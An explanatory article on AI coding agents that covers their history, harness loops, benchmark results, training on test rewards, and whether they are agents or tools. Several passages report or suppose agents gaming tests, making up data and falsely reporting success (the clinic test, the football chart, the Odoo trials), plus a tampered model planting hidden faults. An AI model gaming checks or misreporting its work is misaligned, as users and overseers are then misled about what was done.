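# AI agents that write and test software, and whether they are still tools

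## What coding agents are and where the question comes from

A coding agent is an AI system that takes a description of a program in ordinary language, then writes, runs, tests and fixes the code with little or no supervision. Coding agents became common products in 2025. People who build, use and study them disagree about whether they are still tools in the way that a spreadsheet or a spell-checker is.

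Suppose a small clinic wants an application that lets patients book appointments. With a completion program, a programmer types the start of a line, the program suggests the rest in grey, and the programmer accepts the suggestion or keeps typing. With a chatbot, the programmer describes one piece of the application, gets back a block of code, pastes it into the right file and runs it. If it fails, the programmer copies the error message back into the chat. With a coding agent, someone provides a one-page description in the evening. The agent creates the files, starts the application, tries some bookings, finds that two patients can take the same slot and fixes the fault. By morning, the clinic has an application that passes its tests, and nobody has had to paste any code. The person who once made a decision at every line, and later at every block, may now make only one at the start and one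 at the end.

Some terms of the trade are needed from here on. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text, source code included, to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it gets. A specification is the statement of what the software should do; the clinic's page of description is one. Programmers keep the files of a project in a repository, a store that holds every earlier version beside the current one, so that anyone can see what changed and undo it. A test suite is a collection of programs that run the software and compare its results with the expected ones. One test for the clinic might book the same slot twice and check that the second attempt fails. (A test suite checks only what somebody thought to put in it, which will matter a good deal later.)

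A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits the files of a repository, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until the task is done or it stops. Many coding agents also open pull requests, as programmers do when they want to change code that others share. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the common version. In code review, another person reads the change and approves it or asks for corrections.

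### From completed lines to teams of agents

Code-completion programs came first. On 29 June 2021 GitHub (2021), which runs the largest site for storing and sharing code, opened a technical preview of Copilot, which suggested whole lines or functions as the programmer typed. Copilot ran on OpenAI's Codex language model. Older writing about "Codex" is easy to misread because OpenAI reused the name four years later for a quite different product (Visual Studio Magazine, *The Return of Codex AI*, 2025).

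Systems that took on whole tasks appeared in 2024. SWE-agent, a research system, worked on real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. On 12 March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, which had a command line, a code editor and a web browser inside an isolated computer. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024) showed it reproducing a bug in an algebra program, then writing and testing the fix. Cognition chose the demonstrations itself, and in the company's own benchmark run Devin resolved only about one in seven issues. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, nevertheless sees a qualitative shift from copilots, which respond to single prompts, to these systems, which plan, code and test in a repeated cycle.

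Two products released in 2025 made coding agents ordinary. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Code as a research preview on 24 February, promising in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* to keep the programmer "in the loop at every step". It made Claude Code generally available in May. Its announcement, *Claude 4*, also reported that the Japanese company Rakuten had let the new model reorganise a body of code on its own for seven hours. OpenAI released its Codex agent on 16 May. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the agent worked on many tasks in parallel, each in a separate cloud sandbox, and usually took between one and 30 minutes per task. OpenAI still told users to review all of the code by hand before running it.

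In 2026 developers put many agents on one code base. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, ran hundreds of them for a week on a web browser. Some agents planned, others wrote code and others judged the result. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, quotes Cursor's figure of over a million lines of code. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, describes the browser as buggy and incomplete and quotes Cursor's chief executive as saying it "kind of works". In February Carlini reported, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, that 16 agents had worked for two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, on a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run.

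A project from the summer produced software that is in daily use. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Claude to move Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that four groups of 16 agents went through 535,496 lines in about two days. Nothing compiled at first, and the agents needed some 12 hours to clear about 1,600 compiler errors. All these projects were reported by parties with a stake in them. Cursor sells coding agents, Carlini works at Anthropic, and Sumner has worked there since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025.

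Everyday use is more modest than this, but there is a lot of it. Kumari's *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* describes developers who set one agent to fix a bug while another builds a feature and a third checks existing code. Agents started over 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. That came to 110 million pull requests in a single month, according to GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026), cited in @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*. The count covers changes that began as an agent's draft and doesn't measure how much people rewrote them afterwards.

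### Why the word "agent" settles nothing

The companies that sell these systems use names loosely, so the names don't settle whether the systems are tools. GitHub advertised the Copilot of 2021, which only completed code, as a "pair programmer". Wu called Devin a "teammate". Anthropic introduced Claude Code as an "agentic coding tool" and, a paragraph later, as an "active collaborator", so its marketing could be cited to argue either that Claude Code is an agent or that it is a tool.

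The textbook definition of an agent doesn't help much either, because it also covers simple tools. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard introduction to the field, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count something as an agent if one can regard it as sensing its surroundings and doing things that affect them. A thermostat is an agent by this definition because it senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. So is the 2021 version of Copilot, which takes in the text around the cursor and puts more text on the screen. By this definition, there was no shift from tools to agents. Russell and Norvig offer the notion as a way of analysing systems, and they say outright that it is not meant to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

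The word "agent" has two everyday senses, both more demanding. In the first, an agent acts on someone's behalf. An estate agent, for example, works for an owner who wants a house sold, and she decides whom to ring and when without asking about each call. In the second, an agent is someone with purposes of their own, rather than another person's instrument. The two senses can conflict, since an estate agent who pursued her own purposes with a client's house would be doing her job badly and might be breaking the law.

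A coding agent that works overnight on the clinic's booking system fits the definition "acts on someone's behalf" fairly well, though a sceptic can reply that a dishwasher running overnight does too. It is much harder to establish whether the system has purposes of its own, and a person who reserves the word "agent" for beings that do may well conclude that no program has ever qualified. One respectable definition therefore includes the thermostat, while another may exclude all software, and neither result depends on anything that changed between 2021 and 2026.

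No definition is generally accepted. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, say so at the start of their catalogue of such systems, and they trace the argument back through philosophy, software engineering and the cybernetics of the 1940s. They decline to pick a winner. For practical purposes they borrow a loose description from earlier work, on which a system is agentic if it shows, to some significant degree, a combination of these properties:

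- it can reach a goal without precise instructions on how to do so;
- its actions affect the world with little or no human mediation;
- it behaves as if it were pursuing an objective;
- it makes plans and carries them out step by step.

Casper and colleagues' index covers 67 systems up to the end of 2024, 50 of which specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. But they excluded several programs that propose fixes to a repository, judging that these could not take on an open-ended range of tasks. This can lead to awkward cases in which two programs correctly repair the same bug but only one is in the index.

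### Three views and the facts that divide them

Carlini's compiler shows why people who agree about what happened can still disagree about what to call it. No coordinating program assigned the work, and Carlini mostly let each agent pick its next task, usually the most obvious one left. But he chose the goal, gave some agents special jobs such as merging duplicate code or working on the documentation, and put most of his effort into the tests and environment that kept the agents on course. He also ran them with the usual permission requests turned off, inside containers that limited what they could damage.

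Some people point to the agents' choice of tasks and argue that coding agents are agents, not tools, because they pursue a goal through steps that nobody chose for them. Others point to Carlini's part and argue that the systems are still tools, however long they run, because people set the goal and the standard of success and are responsible for the result. A third group points to the permission setting and argues that agency comes in degrees, and that designers raise or lower it when they decide what a system may do without asking.

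Part of this disagreement is about words, and evidence will not settle it. But the views also depend on different expectations about facts, such as how much software the systems can finish alone, and evidence can help there. Carlini's agents produced a compiler that can build Linux, a very large operating system. However, the compiler had to call on an existing one for one stage of the start-up code on ordinary PCs, and towards the end of the project new features frequently broke old ones. It is easier to describe such a system as something people use if they must regularly step in at the hard parts than if they rarely need to.

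Another is how far people have stopped supervising. People may still read every change made by an agent that could run unsupervised for a week, or read nothing written by a much weaker one. Commercial pressure favours less supervision. In the autumn of 2026, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek argued that human attention had become the bottleneck when many tasks run at once, and it showed a prototype agent. Asianet Newsable's *Weeks Ahead Of Expected Anthropic IPO, DeepSeek Launches Autonomous Coding Agent* reports that the prototype can notice a bug report in a group chat, try to reproduce the fault and submit a fix without anyone asking. Such a system even decides when to begin, which the clinic still decided for itself in the evening. However, this account rests on a company's description of its own prototype.

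The remaining question is whose aim the system follows when the tests don't match what the user intended. The clinic's test from earlier books a slot twice and checks that the second booking fails. If the test always tries nine o'clock on a Monday, an agent could write code that refuses a second booking only at that time. The whole test suite would pass, but the clinic would still double-book patients at other times. Programmers call this test gaming, or reward hacking. One observer will see a system that has replaced the user's aim with its own aim of passing the test, while another will see a machine that did exactly what a badly written test rewarded, and will blame whoever wrote the test.

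## How a coding agent turns a specification into tested software

A language model on its own only produces text. It cannot open a file or start a program, and it retains nothing between requests unless it is sent again. In a coding agent, an ordinary program called the harness makes up for these limits. The harness sends the model the specification, some standing instructions and a list of the tool calls it will accept. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, such as one that reads a named file, replaces some lines in it, or gives a command to the shell (the text interface programmers use to start programs and move files). The model replies with a few lines of reasoning and a tool call. The harness carries out the call and sends back the result, including any error messages, and the model chooses its next call based on that result.

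In pseudocode, which is a program sketched in half-ordinary language, the whole cycle fits in nine lines:

```
history = instructions + permitted tool calls + specification
repeat:
    reply = model(history)
    if reply contains no tool call: stop
    if the call is permitted: result = run(call)
    otherwise: result = "not permitted"
    history = history + reply + result
    if steps, time or money have run out: stop
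    if history is getting too long: history = shorten(history)
```

The language model does nearly all its work in the third line. A programmer wrote the other lines in advance, and they are the same whether the task is a one-line fix or a compiler. The model decides most of the control flow, the order in which steps happen, as it works. The nine lines don't require it to read before editing, or to run a test at any point.

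Researchers often use a minimal harness. In mini-swe-agent, a descendant of the 2024 system SWE-agent, the only kind of tool call is a shell command. *You don't need long context* (2026) describes how the model issues one command at a time and the harness appends each command and its result to the conversation. Studies choose different limits. *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (2026) stops the same harness after 75 steps, while *ProgramBench* (2026) gives each command three minutes and warns the model to finish when fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain.

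But a run usually ends at the fourth line, when the model makes no further requests and reports that the work is done. The basic loop doesn't check that report, though some harnesses do. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes a system for fixing security holes that, after every edit, compiles the program, replays the input that used to crash it and runs the project's existing tests. If any of these fails, the system sends the output back to the model. The run ends when all three succeed, or after 150 turns.

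### An expense tracker, overnight

Suppose a freelance translator wants to know where her money goes. At ten in the evening she puts a file from her bank, april.csv, into an empty repository and types: "Build an expense tracker. It should import files like this one from my bank and show what I spent each month. Test that the import works." She allows the agent to run commands without asking her, and goes to bed. The file is plain text with one payment per line:

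```
03/04/2026, groceries, 42.00
13/04/2026, train, 18.00
```

The bank puts the day before the month. Her request doesn't mention this, and most people wouldn't think to.

| Step | What happens | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The harness sends the request, its instructions and the list of tool calls | The translator wrote the request; the harness's developers wrote the rest |
| 2 | A tool call lists the repository and prints april.csv | The model |
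| 3 | A tool call creates the import program, which reads dates as month/day/year | The model |
| 4 | A tool call creates a test: after the import, April's spending must come to 60.00 | The translator wanted a test; the model chose what to check and worked out the figure |
| 5 | The test runs and fails with the message "time data '13/04/2026' does not match format '%m/%d/%Y'" | The model chose to run it; the message came from the programming language |
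| 6 | The model's reasoning gives the diagnosis: there is no thirteenth month, so the first number must be the day | The model |
| 7 | A tool call changes "%m/%d/%Y" to "%d/%m/%Y" | The model |
| 8 | The test runs again and passes | The model |
| 9 | The model sends a closing summary with no tool call, and the harness stops | The model chose the moment; the developers made this the way a run ends |

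(A real tracker would take many more steps, and a good current model might well get the date right first time.)

The translator chose the aim, the sample file and the permission setting, but made no choices between steps 2 and 8. The model could have acted differently at several points. It could have used a ready-made library that guesses date formats, or stopped to ask her what order the bank writes the day and month in. It could also have gamed the test by deleting the awkward line from the test's data and reporting success.

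The figure in step 4 matters because a weaker test, which only checked that every line imports without an error, could have missed the wrong date format. If all the payments in the file fell in the first twelve days of a month, that test would have passed, and groceries bought on 3 April would have been recorded under 4 March.

A model may also skip testing altogether. TechTarget published a writer's account of asking Cursor's agent for a chart of football's top goal scorers. He told it to begin with a requirements document and wait for his approval, and it did. It then produced the application in under a minute, with no tests, although the other projects in the repository had them. When he asked for tests, it wrote 22. When he later asked it to add each player's pass completion, the agent made up percentages because the data source didn't supply any. This is one person's experience with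 one small program, but it illustrates how much of the process depends on what the user thinks to ask for.

It is less clear how much the model's own tests contribute. *Inside the Scaffold*, a 2026 survey of the source code of coding agents, cites an experiment with a minimal harness in which prompting the model to write more or fewer tests changed the share of solved tasks by at most 2.6 percentage points. The survey suggests that tests the harness requires, like the three checks in the security system, may make more difference than tests left to the model's discretion.

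### What makes long runs possible

The bare loop was not enough for the models of 2024. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) argued in *SWE-agent* that a model needs an interface designed for it, much as programmers need a good editor. Their search command listed results only if there were 50 or fewer, and otherwise returned a message suggesting a narrower search. The file viewer displayed 100 lines at a time. The edit command replaced a range of lines, showed the result and rejected any change that introduced a syntax error.

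Yang and colleagues tested the design on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. A system gets the report and the repository, and it solves the task if the project's tests pass after its change. The researchers also ran an ablation with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks, changing one part of the design at a time and measuring the effect.

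| Interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full SWE-agent interface | 18.0% |
| Plain shell only | 11.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| Edit command without the grammar check | 15.0% |
| Search results shown one by one | 12.0% |
| No search command | 15.7% |
| Whole file shown instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| Only 30 lines shown | 14.3% |

The model did worse with a search command that showed matches one at a time, as many editors for people do, than with no search command at all, because it tended to go through every match until it ran out of budget or context space. The smaller differences in score are weak evidence, since three percentage points is only nine tasks.

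These commands have mostly fallen out of use. *XFlow* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using mini-swe-agent and its plain shell, solved 77.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of 500 tasks. The tasks and models differ from those of 2024, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the lack of a special editor is evidently no longer what holds a model back.

The length of the history is a harder problem to solve. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the harness resends the whole history at every call. If the opening material is p tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) and each step adds k more, a run of n steps makes the model read n·p + k·n(n − 1)/2 tokens in total. If p is 5,000 and k is 1,000, the total is 980,000 tokens for 40 steps and 3.56 million for 80. Providers reduce the bill by storing the part that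 hasn't changed, but the history still fills the context window.

SWE-agent dealt with this crudely, by keeping the last five results in full and collapsing each older one to a single line. It solved 18% of tasks this way, against 15% with the full history. Newer harnesses often have the model summarize the work so far and continue from the summary instead of the original, as in the last line of the pseudocode. This can cause errors that are hard to notice. If the summary of the first hour's work on the expense tracker omits that the bank writes dates with the day first, the model may repeat its earlier mistake when it adds a yearly report. The test from step 4 won't catch the mistake unless the new code goes through the same import.

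An unattended run also needs limits on what it can damage. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which commands can reach only certain files and, often, only certain network addresses. The security system described above works on a fresh copy of the code each time, so a bad edit does no lasting damage. A permission mode determines which tool calls the harness runs immediately and which it holds until a person approves them. A cautious mode might let the model read anything but require approval for every edit and command. If the translator had left her agent in that mode, she would have found it in the morning still waiting for approval on the first file. Carlini had turned off such requests for his compiler agents.

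Harnesses can also divide the work. The main model can use a tool call to start a subagent, which is another run of the loop with its own history. A subagent asked to find every place where the tracker reads a date might go through thirty files and return three lines, and only those three lines enter the main history. Agents can also work in parallel, usually on separate copies of the repository, and a person or a program then has to merge their changes. Cursor's browser project used parallel agents on a large scale.

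The division can also serve as a check. *The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes an outer loop in which an agent tries out a product as a customer would, writes up whatever breaks and repairs it. Models from other companies then review each pull request, and an evaluator that has not seen the code tries the feature. Roy justifies these checks with a case in which 38 unit tests (tests of single pieces of a program) passed while the feature as a whole didn't work at all. According to Roy, the arrangement produced more than 1,094 merged pull requests in seven weeks, and its own tests detected no regressions (things that used to work and stopped working). Roy built the system and is the only author of the account, so the success figures need more caution than the story of the 38 tests, which does not flatter the system.

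### Scripts that nobody supplied

A coding agent's list of permitted tool calls doesn't show everything it can do if the list includes a shell. Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, compare coding agents with a simple banking agent, which might have four functions for reading a balance, withdrawing, depositing and transferring money. A programmer wrote each function and could build safeguards into it, and the banking agent can do only what those functions allow. A coding agent with a shell can write a new program, run it, read the error and fix it during a task. If the translator's bank had supplied scanned statements instead of text files, the model could have installed a program for reading scans and written a short script to run it on each page, though neither she nor the harness's developers had provided for scans.

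Some coding agents build their own tools while they work on a bug. One example is live-SWE-agent, which *SWE-Doctor* (2026) uses for comparison.

Ivanov and colleagues tested the limits of this ability in a fictional company set up in Odoo, a program businesses use to keep sales, stock and staff records. The agent had only a shell, the database password and a few examples of how Odoo stores data. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, it scored above 80% on ten easy tasks, such as issuing invoices or picking the cheapest supplier, but its scores fell sharply as the number of constraints rose. In one task, the company's policy was to order only from American vendors. The database listed each vendor's country, but the agent wrote a script that looked for words like "American" and "Northern" in the vendor's name. The script ran without an error, and the agent almost always reported success in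 these trials whether or not it had succeeded.

That failure shows what changes when the agent writes its own functions. A programmer who wrote a "find American vendors" function for general use would presumably have tested it once and known what it did. The agent wrote this one for a single task, and its flaw would stay hidden unless somebody read the script or checked the orders. The safeguards therefore have to come from the sandbox, the permission mode and some check on the outcome, since they can't be built into the functions as they are in the banking agent.

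### A fixed sequence instead of a loop

It isn't obvious that the model should choose the steps. In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the agents of the time could take 30 or 40 turns or more on a bug, that one bad decision could spoil all the later ones, and that it was then very hard to find where the run had gone wrong. They built a system in which a programmer fixed the order of the steps in advance and the model only supplied the content of each one.

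Agentless first locates the fault. It gives the model the bug report and the repository's tree of file names and has it list suspicious files, and a separate search for similar text adds candidates. The model picks out the relevant classes and functions in those files from their headings alone, then reads the code of the chosen parts and selects the places to edit. It then generates 40 candidate patches, each a set of changed lines. To check them, Agentless has the model write tests that should reproduce the fault, runs these on the unrepaired code, and keeps the most common test among those that reproduce it. It runs the project's existing tests on every patch and keeps the patches that break the fewest. It then runs the new test on these and submits the patch that appears most often among those that pass.

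With this method, some of the 40 candidates for fixing the translator's date bug would put the day first and some wouldn't, and the tests would reject the wrong ones. Unlike in the loop, the model would get no error message from which to diagnose the bug.

Agentless solved 96 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, or 32%, at an average cost of $0.70 per task. The best listed version of SWE-agent solved 23% at $1.62 per task. No open-source agent did better than Agentless, but eight closed commercial systems did, the best solving 43%. Outsiders couldn't inspect how those systems worked, and one was built on an earlier version of Agentless. OpenAI adopted Agentless to demonstrate the coding performance of its own models. So in 2024, letting the model choose its own steps, seemingly the most agent-like feature of a coding agent, contributed little or even did harm.

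The tests Agentless wrote to check its repairs were often unreliable, and the loop shares this weakness. For 213 of the 300 tasks, Agentless produced a test that reproduced the reported fault. But when Xia and colleagues applied the human developers' actual repairs, only 94 of those tests showed that the fault was fixed. Some bug reports don't contain enough information for a proper test. A model that writes its own test, as the translator's did, is relying on a check of similar quality, though models have improved a great deal since.

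A year later, the ranking had changed. In *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, Martinez and Franch (2025) reviewed every public entry up to 17 July 2025. They distinguish fixed execution, where a person sets every step; scaffolded execution, where a person sets the stages and the model chooses what to do within and between them; and emergent autonomy, where the model is given a goal and a set of actions and determines the rest. On SWE-bench Verified, a later version of Agentless scored 50.8%, SWE-agent about 66% and the top entry 75.2%. Design may not explain the whole gap, because the entries used different language models and the newest models were mostly used in the newest entries. Martinez and Franch found no single design that was consistently best.

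Comparisons that use the same model in both systems are more informative but rarer. *OmniCode* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare SWE-agent with Aider, which it classes as a fixed pipeline. SWE-agent did better on most languages and types of task, while Aider did about as well on simpler tasks that needed less iteration. The difference was clearest in C++, where a repair often takes several rounds of compiling and running. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) also notes that fixed sequences struggle when a task needs several rounds of small changes. The date bug fits this pattern, because the useful information appeared only after the first attempt had failed.

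*XFlow*, however, provides weak evidence that enforcing a workflow helps. The same model solved 77.4% of tasks when it directed its own work in mini-swe-agent and 79.8% when a workflow enforced basic habits, such as running the relevant tests. The difference is 12 tasks out of 500 and could be partly luck.

Researchers still sort systems into two groups, as *SWE-AGILE* (2026) does, but many designs now combine them. *TDFlow* (2025) keeps the fixed order of steps and assigns each step to a subagent. The security system described earlier has fixed stages, one of which contains an agent loop. On current evidence, the fixed sequence has lost the advantage it had in 2024, at least on tasks that need several attempts, and a light structure around the loop does no harm and may help a little.

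### Training on test results

This is probably partly because developers have since trained models on this kind of work. They use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, receives a numerical reward for each attempt, and is adjusted to make high-reward behavior more likely. Software suits this method because automated tests can determine the rewards without human review.

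Suppose a model makes eight attempts at repairing a bug. Two pass the tests and get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0, so the average reward is 0.25. A common technique subtracts this average from each attempt's reward, which gives +0.75 for the passing attempts and −0.25 for the failing ones. The training program then makes all the model's text from the passing attempts, including tool calls, more probable in proportion to 0.75, and its text from the failing attempts less probable in proportion to 0.25. Nobody has to label individual steps as good. If the model tends to pass when it looks at the data before writing the import, it learns over thousands of tasks to look first more often.

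*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that this kind of training teaches models how to explore a repository and plan, as well as how to write code. If so, that may weaken the argument for Agentless, which relied on 2024 models being poor at deciding what to do next.

The fixed sequence is also used to train models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to a simplified version of Agentless, so that its model can concentrate on learning to repair code without also having to learn to navigate a repository. *Kimi-Dev* also starts with Agentless-style training, and finds that this makes later training in the full loop more stable and that the model needs less data or computing to reach the same performance.

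Running a test suite for every attempt takes a lot of resources, since each attempt needs a sandbox with the right software installed. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) instead has a second model read each patch and uses its judgement as the reward. The agent in training can search and edit code but can't run anything. This uses fewer resources, but the reward depends on a model's judgement of the code rather than on what the code did when run.

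In either case, the training rewards whatever the scorer accepts, which may not be what a user wanted. Ivanov and colleagues suspect this caused the false reports of success in their Odoo trials. In training, the goal is nearly always code that runs and passes, so a model may learn to equate producing such code with meeting the goal. They did not test this explanation. Testing it would require training models with different rewards and comparing how often each one wrongly claims to have finished.

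### The same model in a different harness

The model and the harness usually come in one product, so users find it hard to tell which of them caused a success or failure. Two sets of results separate their effects.

As part of a large comparison, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran OpenAI's o4-mini on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. At a low reasoning setting, the model solved 54% of them in the SWE-agent harness and 6% in a general-purpose harness. At the high setting, the figures were 50% and 2%. The model dates from 2025 and the set of tasks is small, but differences of 48 points are too large to be chance, so how capable a model looks can depend heavily on its harness.

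In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a harness gets better as its developers work on it. They ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, with the same copy of the model Qwen3-Next-80B. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks twice, for a total of 3,500 runs.

The share of solved tasks ranged from 23% to 39% across releases and averaged 30.5%, with no statistically significant trend and a peak in one of the earliest releases. Token use rose from an average of about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to nearly 668,000 in the latest. Ben Sghaier and colleagues trace this to opening instructions that grew by about 8% and newer releases that took 18% more turns. The two effects multiply because each turn sends the instructions again. Between two releases a day apart,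 token use jumped by 52% while the share of solved tasks stayed at 26%. The second release rewrote the search commands and changed the format of the output the model receives. It had passed all the project's automatic tests, but none of them measured how the agent behaved.

Some of the variation in the success rate must be noise. One task changes the rate by two points in a single run, and the two runs of a task had different outcomes in about one case in eight. The study also tested only one product with one fairly small model, and allowed ten minutes per task. A stronger model might use features that this one couldn't, and better handling of the history might help more on longer tasks. The results therefore don't show that harness work is wasted in general. But a user who finds that an agent has become worse since last week may well be right, even though the model is the same. Changes to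 the parts of the harness that communicate with the model and manage its history coincided most often with worse results.

### An agent that rebuilt itself

The core of a harness is short, so one can ask a coding agent to write one. In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) first had a language model write a 926-word specification for a coding agent, covering the command line, error handling and the loop of calling tools and reading results. He gave it to Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the instruction to implement it in a single Python file. Claude Code produced a working agent that nobody edited by hand. He then gave this new agent the same specification and instruction, and it produced another agent. Monperrus checked both programs against the specification himself and found that both satisfied it.

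He writes the sequence as two equations, in which s is the specification and F stands for having an agent implement it:

agent₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

agent₁ = F(s, agent₀)

Monperrus's agent, which reproduced its own harness, resembles a compiler that can translate its own source code. Compiler writers have long treated self-translation as a milestone because it shows that the language is rich enough to express the compiler. Such a compiler contains everything it needs for the job, whereas the agent relies on a large language model that it reaches over a network, and the experiment did not rebuild that model. Monperrus reports that this works only with recent top models. Older or smaller ones produce programs that don't run or don't behave as specified, which also suggests that most of the ability lies outside the copied file.

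Monperrus concludes that the specification is now the thing to keep and review, and that the code is disposable because an agent can regenerate it at any time. This is persuasive for a program that 926 words can specify. He leaves open whether it holds for specifications of 10,000 or 100,000 words, although he mentions Attractor, a project that publishes a specification of about 34,900 words and treats the code as something to regenerate. The evidence is one person's inspection of two small programs, and he doesn't report how often the procedure would fail if repeated many times.

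The translator's three-sentence specification for her expense tracker doesn't settle the order of day and month, or whether a refund reduces the month's spending. Two agents could build trackers that both do what she wrote but give her different totals. Monperrus suggests giving the same specification to two engineers, or to two different models, and checking whether the programs behave alike. Wherever they differ, the specification was ambiguous and somebody has to decide what it should mean. He also warns that if someone had tampered with the model, a hidden fault could pass into every program it generates, and reading the specification wouldn't reveal it. A compromised compiler can similarly insert a hidden flaw into each new version of itself.

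## The view that coding agents are agents and not tools

The translator's three sentences left most of the expense tracker undecided, and the model decided the rest while she slept. People who hold that coding agents are agents point out that she stated a goal and the system chose how to reach it. It acted directly on her computer and changed its approach when something failed. The best way for an onlooker to predict its next step would have been to ask what it was trying to achieve. On this view, a spreadsheet or a spell-checker has none of these features, so coding agents differ from such tools in kind.

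Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, writes of a "shift from tool to actor". Commentators used to call generative AI a tool whose harm depended on the user, he says, but an AI agent will not only name the best train from Paris to London, it will book the ticket. He puts the shift down to a group of new abilities, planning and tool calling among them. His subject is who answers for a crime in which an AI agent takes part, and he asserts the shift in a paragraph without arguing for it at length. (The definition he starts from comes from a page on the website of IBM, which sells AI agents.)

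Software researchers make similar distinctions for narrower purposes. *Execution-Grounded Security Testing for Coding Agents in Software Engineering Pipelines* (2026) separates coding agents from systems that produce only "inert text". A coding agent runs with permissions delegated by its user, so it can change files, settings and running programs during an ordinary task. If a chatbot suggests a command that deletes the wrong folder, nothing happens until somebody runs it. *AgentStepper* (2026), which presents a debugger for coding agents, defines agency as the ability to make choices and act on them, which excludes programs that send a model a fixed series of requests. By that definition the translator's system was an agent and Agentless was not, although Agentless repaired more bugs in 2024 than the open-source agents did.

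Marketing terms such as "teammate" and "agentic coding tool" are poor evidence of whether coding agents are tools. The companies that sell them have obvious commercial reasons both to present a product as a colleague and to call it a tool when it does damage.

### Two definitions from the 1990s

Researchers argued over the word "agent" long before language models could write code. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) distinguished a strong notion of agency, which describes a system in terms such as belief and intention, from a weak one that they thought fairly uncontroversial. The weak notion requires four properties.

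| Property | What it requires | In the expense-tracker run |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system works without direct human intervention and has some control over its own actions | The translator slept through every step between her request and the closing summary |
| Reactivity | It perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes | The model read the error message and changed the date format |
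| Initiative | It pursues goals and doesn't merely respond | The model looked at the bank's file before writing any code, though nobody had told it to |
| Social ability | It communicates with other agents, possibly including people | The model wrote a summary, but never asked which way round the bank writes its dates |

Social ability is the weakest of the four properties here, though a model that starts subagents and reads their reports shows more of it. Initiative is also partial, because the agent would have done nothing without her request. *AI Agentic Programming* (2025), a survey of the field, applies the same four properties and finds that coding agents increasingly fit the classical definitions of an agent, especially when they have memory and planning routines.

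Wooldridge and Jennings also quote a 1994 description of a "softbot", or software robot, that acts by running shell commands, such as one that moves a file, and perceives by running others, such as one that lists a directory. That describes mini-swe-agent almost exactly. So this kind of agent is about thirty years old, and anyone who thinks software went from tool to agent in 2025 has to explain what today's systems have that a softbot lacked.

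*Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (Franklin and Graesser, 1996) distinguishes autonomous agents from other software. It defines an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and whose actions affect what it senses later. A payroll program does not meet this definition because its output doesn't normally affect what it reads next, and because it runs once and then sits idle until the next call. A compiler falls short for the same reasons.

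The expense-tracker run easily meets the condition that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. The import program that the model wrote in step 3 caused the error that it read in step 5, and that error led to the edit in step 7. It is less clear that the run meets the condition of acting over time, because a coding agent is as idle between tasks as a payroll program is between runs. But Franklin and Graesser expect only that a software agent, once started, typically runs until it decides to stop, as this one did.

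Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda" includes goals that another agent has designed into the software. The translator's request for an expense tracker therefore gave the system an agenda in their sense, and nobody has to show that the system wanted to build one. Reading the phrase to mean a purpose that could conflict with its user's would make the condition much stronger.

They also say that a spell checker that monitored a person's typing and corrected the text as they went might well be an agent. If so, the Copilot of 2021 might be one too, since it processed code as the programmer typed and suggested the next line. Their definition separates coding agents from compilers, but perhaps not from code completion.

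### Predicting a run from its aim

The premise about prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose paper *Intentional Systems* (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, one works out what the circuits will do from their present state and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one assumes the machine works as designed and traces through its program. From the intentional stance, one treats the machine as a rational agent with certain information and goals, and asks which move would best serve those goals. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope was to use the intentional stance.

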